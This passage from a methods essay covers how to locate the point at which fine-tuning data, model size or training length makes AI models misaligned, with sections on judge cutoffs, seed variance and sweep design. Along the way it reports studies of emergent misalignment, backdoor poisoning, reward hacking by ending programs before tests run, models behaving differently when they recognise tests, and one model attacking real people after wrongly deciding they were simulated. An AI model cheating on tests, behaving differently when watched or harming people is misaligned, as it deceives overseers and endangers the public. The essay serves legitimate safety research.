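Φ((c − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share goes from 10% to 90% while the average falls by about 2.6σ. If σ is 5, that takes 13 points, or about two thirds of a factor of ten, and the result looks like a fairly abrupt jump. If σ is 25, it takes 64 points, or more than three factors of ten. The average score follows exactly the same line in both cases.

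Changing the cutoff below which an answer counts as misaligned also moves the threshold. With a cutoff of 30, half the answers count as misaligned when the average score falls to 30. With a cutoff of 50, this happens when the average falls to 50, which takes a tenth as much bad data.

To estimate p(x), the researcher needs a second cutoff for the share of misaligned answers at which a model counts as failing. If this cutoff is 5%, a model with σ = 5 fails when its average score drops to about 38, while a model with σ = 25 fails at about 71. A report of a threshold should therefore give both cutoffs and the target for p(x).

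Nadaf found that the judge in his experiments used only about ten different scores, so the rate of answers scoring below 30 mostly measured how often the judge gave one particular score. With a judge like this, a small change in the cutoff may have no effect or may reclassify a large block of answers at once. One remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, which gives a finer scale.

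Nadaf's main measure doesn't require a judge to score each new answer. For each question, he kept one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each. The measure is the average log probability of the misaligned answers minus that of the aligned ones. It can detect small changes long before the model starts to produce misaligned answers. However, it rose on average both when he trained on insecure code and when he trained on the same code presented as educational material, which is supposed to be the harmless control. A rise in this measure alone therefore can't establish that a model is becoming misaligned.

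### Scoring the same answers again

A researcher can change the cutoff without training anything, since the answers and scores already exist. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites Gupta and colleagues (2026), who found that misalignment rates shifted substantially when they scored identical outputs with different judges or cutoffs. Domingues and colleagues set up a similar check for their own benchmark, with three cutoffs for coherence and five for misalignment, from 10 to 50, and compare how the 15 combinations rank the models.

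Bakman and colleagues, by contrast, report that their results are robust to the cutoff. Schreiber and Goldstein compared two ways of deciding whether a model had become misaligned, one using its average score and the other the share of answers below a cutoff. Both gave the same classification for all 23 combinations of model and seed, with 7 misaligned and 16 not.

These checks are good evidence that some conclusions about how models rank or whether training made them misaligned don't depend on the exact cutoff, but they don't show that the location of a threshold is stable. In the invented example above, more bad data means more misaligned answers at every cutoff, yet the threshold moves by a factor of ten. A threshold search should repeat the whole estimate at several cutoffs and report how far the threshold moves.

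When the measured values are far from the cutoff, a moderate change in the cutoff does not affect the results. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training, so doubling the cutoff would not have changed any of those results.

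### False alarms and missed failures

A low cutoff for the share of misaligned answers can pick up effects that have nothing to do with bad data. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, describes one model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences and another fine-tuned on harmless scatological ones. Under the usual scoring rule, 54 of the first model's 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.9%), as were 47 of the second model's 1,039 (4.5%). With a 5% cutoff, the first model would fail and the second would pass, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

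Nadaf saw something similar. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers out of 400. Comparing the insecure-code models only with the unmodified model would have suggested that the insecure code was harmful, even though the control models, trained on the educational version, did at least as badly.

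In a sweep over the share of bad data, the runs with no bad data serve as the control. A sweep over training length or the number of examples needs a control at each setting, because longer fine-tuning on any data may raise the rate of misalignment. For 12 of their 13 training sets, Domingues and colleagues provide a control set with the same questions and aligned answers. They find almost no misalignment on their own benchmark in models trained on these control sets.

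Judges can also miss failures, particularly borderline ones. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns misalignment caused by harmful text in the prompt, human raters checked a judge on 320 answers. The judge caught 85% of the misaligned answers and correctly passed 99% of the others. In a separate audit of 80 answers, which included cases near the cutoff, the rater agreed with all 14 of the judge's flags but found 20 failures the judge had missed.

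The judge caught 14 of 34 failures in that audit, or 41%. The sample was not typical, so this figure doesn't describe the judge's accuracy in general. But answers near the cutoff are likely to be most common near a threshold. If the judge catches 41% of misaligned answers there and flags no acceptable ones, a model must give misaligned answers 24% of the time before the measured rate reaches 10%, so the measured threshold comes later than the real one. Human checks at a few settings around the apparent onset would be more useful than the same number spread evenly over the sweep.

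### When models recognize tests

Language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently because of it. This becomes a confound if recognition increases with the quantity being varied. Maze agents don't have this problem, and it may be minor in a sweep that fine-tunes the same model on different mixtures of data. It is more serious in sweeps over model size or amount of training, because larger or longer-trained models may be better at recognizing tests.

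Let r be the share of test cases that a model recognizes, u its failure rate when it doesn't recognize the test and t its failure rate when it does. The measured failure rate is

(1 − r) · u + r · t

Suppose that over a sweep, the failure rate in unrecognized situations (u) rises from 10% to 60%, while the share of situations the model recognizes (r) rises from 10% to 90%. If the failure rate in recognized situations (t) stays at 5%, the measured rate rises only from 9.5% to 10.5%. The researcher would see an almost flat line and find no threshold, although the failure rate in unrecognized situations has increased sixfold.

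Models in at least one series are recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects figures from Anthropic's audits, in which a judge assessed whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

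An experiment on the same forum suggests that the effect can change quickly between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%, so it widened the gap between the models from 23 to 46 percentage points. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

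Researchers can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model behaves better when it knows it is in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

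If larger models mention tests more often, discarding the cases in which a model mentions a test removes more of the larger models' results and leaves a different mix of cases at each setting. The discarded failures may also matter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not part of its test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

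A better check is to test models from both ends of the sweep with and without added information about the test, including its purpose. If the information changes the failure rate much more at one end, recognition of the test may be creating or hiding the threshold. Reading the models' reasoning can help estimate r, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and its accompanying technical report adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

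## How differences between random seeds blur a threshold

Even with a well-chosen axis and a reliable test, two runs at the same setting can produce different models. The test also adds some randomness, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a study of how to train models on hard problems, separates these two sources. A new training seed gives a new model, while a new evaluation seed only gives new answers from the same model. In its experiments, the variation between training seeds was about fifty times as large as the variation between evaluation seeds. Error bars from many answers by one model therefore describe that model well but give almost no information about p(x), the share of seeds that would fail.

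### Why single-seed curves jump

Zhao and colleagues used enough seeds to see the whole range of results at each model size. They trained 250 small models per size to count and 200 per size to add. A counting model receives two numbers and writes out the sequence from one to the other. Training sequences had a length of at most 30, and test sequences had a length of 60. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers varied model size by adding layers or widening them.

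They then drew curves in the usual way, joining the results that shared a seed number, one from each size. They scored each curve for evenness ("linearity") and abruptness ("breakthroughness"). Linearity is the difference between the best and worst results divided by the root mean square of the steps between neighbouring sizes. Breakthroughness divides the same difference by the root median square. For example, if a curve climbs by 0.97 in five equal steps, both scores are 5. If one step accounts for 0.93 and the other four for 0.01 each, linearity drops to 2.3 while breakthroughness rises to 97, because the one large step doesn't affect the median. On the counting task, seed 205 had the highest linearity and seed 93 the highest breakthroughness, although both used the same data and hyperparameters.

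Zhao and colleagues point out that a shared seed does not meaningfully connect models of different sizes, because their initial weights are unrelated. A single-seed curve is in effect a series of separate draws, one from the distribution of results at each size. At many sizes, the results fell into a good cluster and a bad one. The curve jumps when two neighbouring draws come from different clusters, and otherwise follows the gradual change within one cluster.

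Across all seeds, the share of addition models that reached 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually with size, as did the average accuracy of those models. But the most common result jumped, because it switches from the bad cluster to the good one as soon as the good one becomes larger, and a rise in the success rate from 45% to 55% is enough for that. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get something close to the most common result, and so will usually see a jump.

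The same thing would happen in the invented maze example. Suppose the team trains one agent at each of seven shares of distinguishing levels: 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Although the failure probability falls gradually over this range, about 85% of such sweeps would show only failures up to some share and only successes above it. The apparent jump would lie between 0.01 and 0.03 in 37% of sweeps, and between 0.03 and 0.1 in another 37%.

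Reusing one seed at every setting does not solve this problem. In a sweep over training data, unlike one over model size, a shared seed can give every run the same initial weights, so their results may be correlated. The curve may then look smoother, but the effects of that one seed are present at every point. Using new seeds at each setting makes the curve more ragged but the threshold estimate more trustworthy.

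### Clusters that are not caused by a cutoff

A cutoff can turn a smooth change into a jump, so the two clusters might come from the way Zhao and colleagues scored the models. Their main score, exact match, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. They therefore replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token in each answer. Loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct token. The addition models still formed two clusters, which makes sense if some had learned a method that works for longer numbers and the others had not.

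They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a real language model with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture they tested.

| Share of MMLU data | Accuracy of the 80 models |
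|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing gives 25%, so success here mostly means learning to answer in the required format. The two clusters at 10% were also visible in the models' loss on the exam, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). In some other mixtures, clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The training loss of 80 seeds formed one smooth peak, so training loss alone gave no sign that the runs were about to split.

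All 80 models inherited most of their weights from the same pretrained model, so their results may vary by a different amount than those of 80 models trained from scratch. The experiment is still one of the best available examples of a threshold in a data mixture. The setting where half the seeds succeed must lie between 5% and about 20%, and a study with one seed per mixture could have placed it at either end of that range.

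In their third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves the first auxiliary. Both rules gave the right answer on every question in training, which makes this experiment closer to goal misgeneralization. The models also practised copying statements, and the researchers varied how many of these contained nested clauses, which favour the correct rule. They then tested 80 seeds per mixture on sentences where the two rules give different questions.

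Average accuracy jumped from near 0% to 80% when nested sentences made up 10% of the copied statements. At that share, some seeds scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements were nested, some seeds still learned the wrong rule. In a case like this, the failure probability levels off above zero, and a developer may find no setting that brings it below 1%.

Model size also affected the pattern. With 90% nested sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, so each applied the rules inconsistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and a few scored 0%.

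### The first success and the usual result

The smallest size at which any seed succeeds may be much smaller than the size at which most seeds do. In the addition task, no model with fewer than three layers generalized to longer numbers. In the sweep over width, no model with fewer than two attention heads per layer did. A separate cluster of successful models appeared abruptly at three layers and at two heads, but failure remained the most common result until the models were larger still. In the counting task, single-layer models handled the lengths they had trained on almost perfectly, but none could handle longer sequences, whatever their width.

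For alignment failures, the smallest amount of bad data that can misalign at least one seed differs from the amount that misaligns half of them. A developer who plans to train one large model and deploy it widely may care more about the smallest amount, which is also much harder to find. If 10% of seeds fail at some setting, there is a 73% chance that three runs will show no failures. At 95% confidence, three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability as high as 63%. With 200 such runs, the limit falls to 1.5%.

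In the counting task, when the researchers kept the depth at four layers and increased the width, average accuracy first fell and then rose again. Accuracy among the models that succeeded kept rising with width, so the average dipped because fewer models succeeded. A curve like this can cross 50% twice, and a search designed to find one crossing may report whichever it reaches first.

### Two seeds per model

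Studies of misalignment in large models can rarely run more than a few seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein used two for nearly all of their 12 open models. The table covers the five models that became misaligned at least once. It shows how much worse each scored, on a scale from 0 to 10, when trained on insecure code than when trained on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

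| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein call misalignment consistent when the difference is significant on both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B qualify, and they suggest a size threshold above 200 billion parameters. Two seeds are a weak basis for sorting models. If exactly half of a model's seeds led to misalignment, it would look consistently misaligned a quarter of the time, unaffected a quarter of the time and mixed half the time. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed qualifying as consistent, with a p-value of 0.051 on its first seed, where the difference was almost as large as one that was significant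 for Qwen3-235B. If it had qualified, the apparent threshold would have moved to 70 billion parameters or below.

There are other reasons to doubt a threshold at 200 billion parameters. One of the two largest models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, was misaligned on only one seed. The study included no open model between 120 and 235 billion parameters. It included GPT-4o, which became misaligned, but that model's size of about 200 billion is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a couple of large models, or differences between model families, could explain the correlation between size and misalignment.

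The type of bad data also matters. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, including one with 4 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues also found misalignment in models with well below 200 billion parameters. Across eight models and 13 data sets, susceptibility had no clear relationship with size, and the most affected model had 14 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, though, their models averaged 0% misaligned answers on the eight standard questions, which fits the finding that this kind of data seldom makes smaller models misaligned.

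They used one seed per combination of model and data set, and their confidence intervals account only for variation in the choice of test questions. The interval for Gemma-3-12B, for example, runs from 0.213 to 0.225 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. A second seed could easily give a result outside that range. Together, the two studies suggest that larger models tend to become more misaligned after training on insecure code, but they don't establish a size below which models are safe.

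Two seeds also give only a rough estimate of when misalignment appears during training. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe steps were 24 and 12, which gives a standard deviation of 8.5 steps. If the last safe step is normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation is about 4 to 270 steps, although the whole run lasted only around 40. If nothing distinguishes the seeds in advance, a third run has a one-in-three chance of becoming misaligned earlier than both. A step counted as "safe" if 720 answers from each model showed no significant difference, so a test with more answers might put the last safe step earlier.

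### Spread between runs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model has to try a behavior by chance before rewards can strengthen it, which is another reason runs can differ. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that reward hacking can make a model broadly misaligned. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose when a run began to cheat, but there was no such rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

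In their plots over training time, Jose and Stastny average misalignment separately for runs that cheated and runs that never did, which is sensible for studying what cheating does to a model. To estimate p(x) for the whole training procedure, one has to combine the two groups and count the runs that never cheated as non-failures.

Misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 among the models that cheated, and from 0.37 to 0.55 among models that had first trained on documents presenting such cheating as acceptable. The two ranges don't overlap, so the documents probably made misalignment worse. But with a failure cutoff of 0.45, models trained on the documents would fail on some seeds and pass on others. The error bars in the paper's main comparison are calculated from answers pooled across all the runs, and an appendix gives the results of each run.

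Differences between seeds can be larger than any other effect in a study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, then spent weeks and built five new data sets trying to explain small differences in accuracy between training recipes. When they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point gap was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured. They calculated that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably, and about 40 to detect an effect half that size.

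Sometimes the noise comes mainly from the test. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, some runs seemed better aligned than others with an equal or higher training loss. The largest such difference shrank steadily as they increased the evaluation sample, so collecting more answers was the right remedy. A researcher can check for this with little compute by testing the existing models again.

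### How many seeds and how many answers

A formula shows what each remedy can achieve. Suppose researchers train S models at one setting and collect m answers from each. The variance of the average misalignment rate is

B/S + W/(S · m)

B is the variance between seeds, which measures how widely the models' true rates differ. W is the variance within a run, which measures how much single answers vary around their own model's rate, averaged over the seeds. Collecting more answers from each model reduces only W's contribution to the uncertainty in the average rate, while adding seeds reduces the contributions of both B and W.

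Suppose half of all seeds produce a model that misbehaves in 40% of its answers, and the other half produce one that never misbehaves. The average is 20%, and every model is 20 points away from it, so B is 0.2², or 0.04. W is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0, or 0.12. With 3 seeds and 1,000 answers each, the first term alone gives a standard error of 11.5 points, and the second raises it only to 11.6. Researchers who pooled all 3,000 answers and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points.

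With three seeds, the measured average will be close to 0%, 13%, 27% or 40%, depending on how many of the three models misbehave. A pooled 95% interval would extend less than 2 points to either side of that average, so it would almost never include the true average of 20%.

With three seeds, collecting ten times as many answers would leave the standard error at 11.5 points. Spreading the original 3,000 answers across 12 seeds, 250 each, would halve it to 5.8. Even 20 answers from each of the 12 seeds would give a standard error of 6.2, so 240 answers from 12 seeds give a much more precise estimate than 3,000 from three.

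If training a model costs as much as collecting k answers, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to collect

m = √(k · W/B)

answers per model. In the example W/B is 3, so if a run costs as much as 10,000 answers, the best number is about 170. Any further money should go towards another seed.

Researchers don't know B beforehand, but they can estimate it from the spread of the run averages after subtracting the part due to test noise. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) does this for the validation loss of a model with 50 million parameters. It subtracts the variance due to a limited validation set from the variance across seeds, and gets a standard deviation between seeds of 0.00267. This method can fail with very few seeds. In the example above, three seeds all land in the same group one time in four, and the estimated spread between seeds is then close to zero.

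For p(x) itself, each model counts as a single failure or success, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/S)

Suppose a share p of seeds produce a model that shows the failure. The standard error in estimating p is largest at p = 50%, where it is 29 percentage points with 3 seeds and 14 with 12. Sampling more answers from each model helps classify that model correctly, but it doesn't reduce this error.

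Differences between seeds shift the estimated threshold most when the transition is wide. Near the midpoint of a logistic curve, an error of d in the failure probability moves the estimated midpoint by about 4s · d, where s is the curve's scale. In the maze example s is 0.25, so 12 runs at a share of 0.03 locate the midpoint to within a factor of about 1.4 (one standard deviation). If s were 0.05, 12 runs would locate it to within 7%.

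### When to repeat a setting

A team with 12 runs left could put all of them at one setting or spread them over 12. If it trusts the logistic shape, it loses little information by spreading them. The information one run gives about the midpoint is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure. This product is 0.25 at the midpoint and still 0.21 where p is 30% or 70%. In the maze example, 12 runs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between shares of 0.015 and 0.06 would give about 89% as much information as 12 runs at the midpoint of 0.03. The team couldn't deliberately put all 12 runs at the midpoint anyway, because it doesn't know where the midpoint is.

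Repeats at a single setting also can't separate the midpoint from the steepness, which requires runs at other settings. If 8 of 12 agents fail at a share of 0.02, the midpoint is about 0.022 when s is 0.05, 0.030 when s is 0.25, and 0.099 when s is 1.

Repeated runs are necessary when the shape of the curve is in doubt. If a team trains one agent per setting and sees returns of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 at three neighbouring settings, the low value could be an unlucky seed or a real dip. Several more runs at the middle setting would help tell which, and would also show whether agents there fall into two clusters or all do moderately badly. Rare clusters take many runs to find. If one seed in ten behaves differently, a team needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

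Repeats are also the most direct way to measure noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied 16 combinations of training choices, using a statistical model with as many coefficients as there were runs with the first seed, which left no data for estimating the noise. The researchers first had to assume that most of the choices had no effect, and on that basis estimated the noise in the estimated effects on the loss at 0.0102. They then added a second seed for every combination and a few extra runs of one of them, and found a standard deviation between runs of only 0.0036. A threshold search can also use pairs of runs at many settings to measure the typical noise without concentrating runs at one setting. However, the noise in a threshold search usually varies across the range, so an average over the whole range would understate it near the transition.

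Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, worked out a rule for choosing between a repeat and a new setting one run at a time. They model the unknown curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every setting, and choose the run that will most reduce the average uncertainty over the whole range. A run at a new setting x reduces it by

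G(x) / (v(x) + r(x))

Here v(x) is the current uncertainty about the curve at x, expressed as a variance, and r(x) is the variance of the noise in a single run there. G(x) measures how much the curve at x would reveal about the rest of the range. Let R be the reduction from the best available repeat. Repeating is the better choice if, at every possible new setting,

r(x) ≥ G(x)/R − v(x)

Trying a new setting loses its advantage over repeating an old one when single runs are noisy enough. In one illustration, two scenarios have the same noise at the five settings already tried but different noise at the untried settings between those five. That difference alone makes the best sixth run a repeat in one scenario and a new setting in the other.

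This rule accounts for only the next run, so it leaves out one benefit of trying a new setting, which is that the team can repeat it later. Binois and colleagues therefore also compare short plans. With a horizon of three, for example, they consider trying a new setting now and repeating afterwards, or repeating once, twice or three times before trying a new one. They carry out the first step of the best plan, then recalculate. Longer horizons tended to produce more repeats, though the association was weak.

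They want an accurate curve everywhere, whereas a threshold search needs accuracy only near the crossing. They also assume that noise follows a bell curve, which poorly describes runs that fall into two clusters. But they conclude that giving every setting the same number of repeats is often wasteful, and that applies to a threshold search too. When each result is either failure or success, the noise variance is 0.25 where half the seeds fail and about 0.01 where 1% or 99% do. In the maze example, ten agents trained at a share of 0.001 would almost certainly all fail, so the last nine would add very little to what the team learned from the first.

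## Designs fixed in advance: grids, random draws and log-uniform draws

A team that fixes its design in advance chooses every setting before it sees any results. It can start all its runs at once and needs no software to choose the next setting. However, many runs will use settings where almost every agent fails or almost every agent succeeds, and those runs provide little information about the threshold. The number of such runs depends on how the team spreads its settings and on the scale it uses.

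### The gap around the threshold

Suppose for now that the failure rate jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold, so one run per setting is enough. The threshold then lies between the last failure and the first success, and a good design keeps that interval small.

A grid spaces the settings evenly. If the range has length 1 and the team puts n settings inside it, every gap has length 1/(n + 1). A grid that includes both ends of the range has gaps of 1/(n − 1), which is almost the same when n is large. The maze example's range spans five factors of ten, so 48 evenly spaced settings inside it on a base-10 logarithmic axis leave gaps of 5/49, or about 0.1. The upper end of the bracket is then 1.26 times the lower end.

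If the team draws its n settings at random, the average gap is still 1/(n + 1), but the expected gap around the threshold is about 2/(n + 1), twice as long as on the grid. The gap is longer because the threshold is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Cut the Knot's *Expectation of Interval Length on Circle* explains the doubling with a circle. If we bend the range into a circle and mark the threshold on it as one more point, the circle has n + 1 points and n + 1 arcs, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The gap around the threshold consists of the two arcs that meet there.

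On a straight range the ends cut some gaps short. For a threshold at position t, between 0 and 1, the exact expected gap is

[2 − t^(n+1) − (1 − t)^(n+1)] / (n + 1)

With 48 draws, the correction is negligible unless the threshold is very close to one end. The maze team would expect a bracket about 0.2 orders of magnitude wide, with its upper end around 1.6 times its lower end. By chance, the random bracket is narrower than the grid's about one time in four and more than three times as wide about one time in five.

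On a single axis, a grid is the better choice if the curve is a jump. Its advantage is less clear if the curve is gradual. In the maze example, about 11 of the 48 grid settings fall within the transition width, where failures and successes are mixed. Neighbouring runs disagree in about five places on average, and each is a bracket. To get one estimate from these brackets, the team has to fit a curve to all the results, and the length of a single gap no longer describes how good the design is.

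### When several hyperparameters vary

Random draws do much better than grids when a sweep covers several hyperparameters. The standard reference, *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012), compares the two for tuning neural networks. It illustrates the weakness of grids with nine runs and two hyperparameters, only one of which has much effect. A three-by-three grid tests just three values of the hyperparameter that matters, repeating each with three values of the other, while nine random draws test nine.

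Bergstra and Bengio then measured the effect on eight image-classification data sets, comparing random search with results from an earlier study that had tuned the same kind of network with grids. The best of eight random runs over seven hyperparameters matched or beat grid searches that had averaged 100 runs. To find out why, they fitted a statistical model of how accuracy depended on each hyperparameter. Only one to four of the seven mattered on any one data set. The learning rate always did, but which others mattered varied between data sets, so no small grid could have suited them all. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters would already take 256 runs.

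Random search did less well against an expert. For a more complicated type of network with up to 32 hyperparameters, Bergstra and Bengio compared 128 random runs with an earlier search that combined grids with manual adjustments and used 41 runs on average. Random search found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The expert could adjust the search in response to earlier results, which a fixed design does not allow.

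These experiments were meant to find the best setting, but the argument about wasted values also applies to thresholds. Suppose the maze team also wants to vary the learning rate and the size of the network. A 4 × 4 × 3 grid would use all 48 runs but test only four shares of distinguishing levels, at best a factor of ten apart, while random draws would test 48 shares in the same number of runs.

If the learning rate shifts the threshold, the failure curve along the share axis becomes an average of many curves with different midpoints, and this average is less steep than any of them. If the midpoints vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the transition width grows from 1.1 to about 1.7 orders of magnitude. A team that leaves the learning rate out of its analysis will then mistake a fairly steep transition for a gradual one.

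Bergstra and Bengio suggest a compromise for studying one hyperparameter while others vary. The team draws one set of random values for the others and reuses it at every value of the hyperparameter under study. For example, the team could draw eight combinations of learning rate and network size and train all eight at each of six shares. Differences in results between shares then can't come from having drawn different learning rates, but the team again tests only six shares.

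Random draws also let the team stop early, or add runs if more processors become free, without redesigning the sweep. If a run crashes, the team can drop it, as long as the crash had nothing to do with the setting. On a grid, losing one run doubles the gap between settings at that point.

### Sobol sequences

Random points leave clusters and gaps. With 48 draws, the largest gap averages about 9% of the range, more than four times the gap on a grid. Space-filling sequences, of which Sobol's is the best known, spread points more evenly and still give reasonable coverage if the team stops early. On one axis, Sobol's sequence starts in the middle of the range, then fills in the quarter points, then the eighths, and so on. On the maze team's logarithmic axis, the first share is about 0.003, the next two are about 0.0002 and 0.06, and after 48 points no gap is longer than 1/32 of the range. With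 several hyperparameters, the sequence also covers each axis evenly when viewed individually, so it avoids the grid's repeated values.

Bergstra and Bengio tested several such designs in a simulation. They hid 100 target regions, one at a time, each filling 1% of a space with three or five dimensions, and counted how many each design hit with up to 512 points. A set of T random points hits such a target with probability 1 − 0.99^T, which is 38% for 48 points and 63% for 100. The Sobol sequence did consistently better, but only by a few percentage points, with the largest advantage between 100 and 300 points. Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts every axis into equal slices and puts one point in each slice, did no better than random draws. Some grids were best at finding cube-shaped targets, but most grids came last, and none was competitive when the target was long and thin.

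For 48 runs on several axes, the gain from a Sobol sequence is therefore small. It is more useful on one axis, where it spaces points almost as evenly as a grid and the team doesn't have to choose the number of runs beforehand. But as with a grid, losing one point can leave a noticeable gap.

### Log-uniform draws

So far the maze team has worked on a logarithmic axis. To draw settings at random on such an axis, it draws the logarithm uniformly and converts it back. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, then

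v = a · (b/a)^u

is a log-uniform draw between a and b. With a = 0.00001 and b = 1, for example, u = 0.7 gives a share of about 0.03. On the plain scale, the density of these draws is

f(v) = 1 / (v · ln(b/a))

which falls as v rises. The probability of landing between c and d is ln(d/c)/ln(b/a), so it depends only on the ratio of d to c. Each of the five factors of ten gets about 9.6 of the 48 runs. Uniform draws on the plain scale would put about 43 of the 48 above a share of 0.1, and on average fewer than one below 0.01.

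Bergstra and Bengio drew learning rates, numbers of hidden units and training iterations log-uniformly, rounding to whole numbers where necessary. Each can plausibly span several factors of ten, and doubling a small value may matter as much as doubling a large one.

Zero needs separate runs because it has no logarithm, so log-spaced settings never reach it. Bergstra and Bengio set a penalty on large weights to exactly zero in half their runs and drew it log-uniformly in the rest. Half would be far too many for the maze team, but a few runs with no distinguishing levels would show whether agents fail without them.

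Some quantities act roughly linearly, so going from 0.5 to 0.6 matters about as much as going from 0.9 to 1.0. Bergstra and Bengio used uniform draws for the fraction of the data's variance to keep, which ranged from 0.5 to 1, and for some multipliers on the initial weights.

A logarithmic axis also works badly for a share whose threshold is close to 1. Suppose models become misaligned somewhere between 75% and 90% bad data. Of 48 log-uniform draws between 0.00001 and 1, fewer than one on average would land in that range. Yet the share of good data falls from 25% to 10% across it, which is a large change if good examples protect the model. The log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), are a better axis here because they spread out both ends of the scale, so 1%, 10%, 90% and 99% are well separated.

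A team that doesn't know which scale is right can ask on which one the transition would be about equally wide wherever the threshold was. If the team can't tell, spreading the settings over both scales is a reasonable hedge.

### How much each run reveals

To compare designs when the curve is gradual, the team needs to know how much a run at setting x contributes to the estimate of the midpoint m. If the midpoint moves by a small distance d, the failure probability at x changes by d · p(1 − p)/s, where s is the scale of the logistic curve. The result of one run, counted as 0 or 1, has variance p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in a run as the square of this sensitivity divided by the variance, which gives

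p(1 − p)/s²

Information from independent runs adds up, and the standard error of the estimated midpoint is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. In the maze example s is 0.25, so a run at the midpoint, a share of 0.03, contributes 0.25/0.0625, or 4 units. A run at 0.001, where 99.7% of agents fail, contributes about 0.04. More than ninety such runs would be needed to match one at the midpoint.

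If n runs are spread evenly over a range of length L that includes the whole transition, the total is close to n/(sL), and the standard error is

√(sL/n)

With 48 log-uniform runs over five factors of ten, this is √(0.25 × 5/48), or 0.16 on a log10 scale. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, a factor of about 2.1, so an estimate of 0.03 has an interval from roughly 0.015 to 0.062.

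An evenly spaced logarithmic grid gives the same result without the variation from one set of draws to another. That variation is modest here, with the interval spanning a factor of between 1.9 and 2.3 in about two thirds of random designs. The grid's advantage grows as the transition narrows, because fewer random runs land inside the transition.

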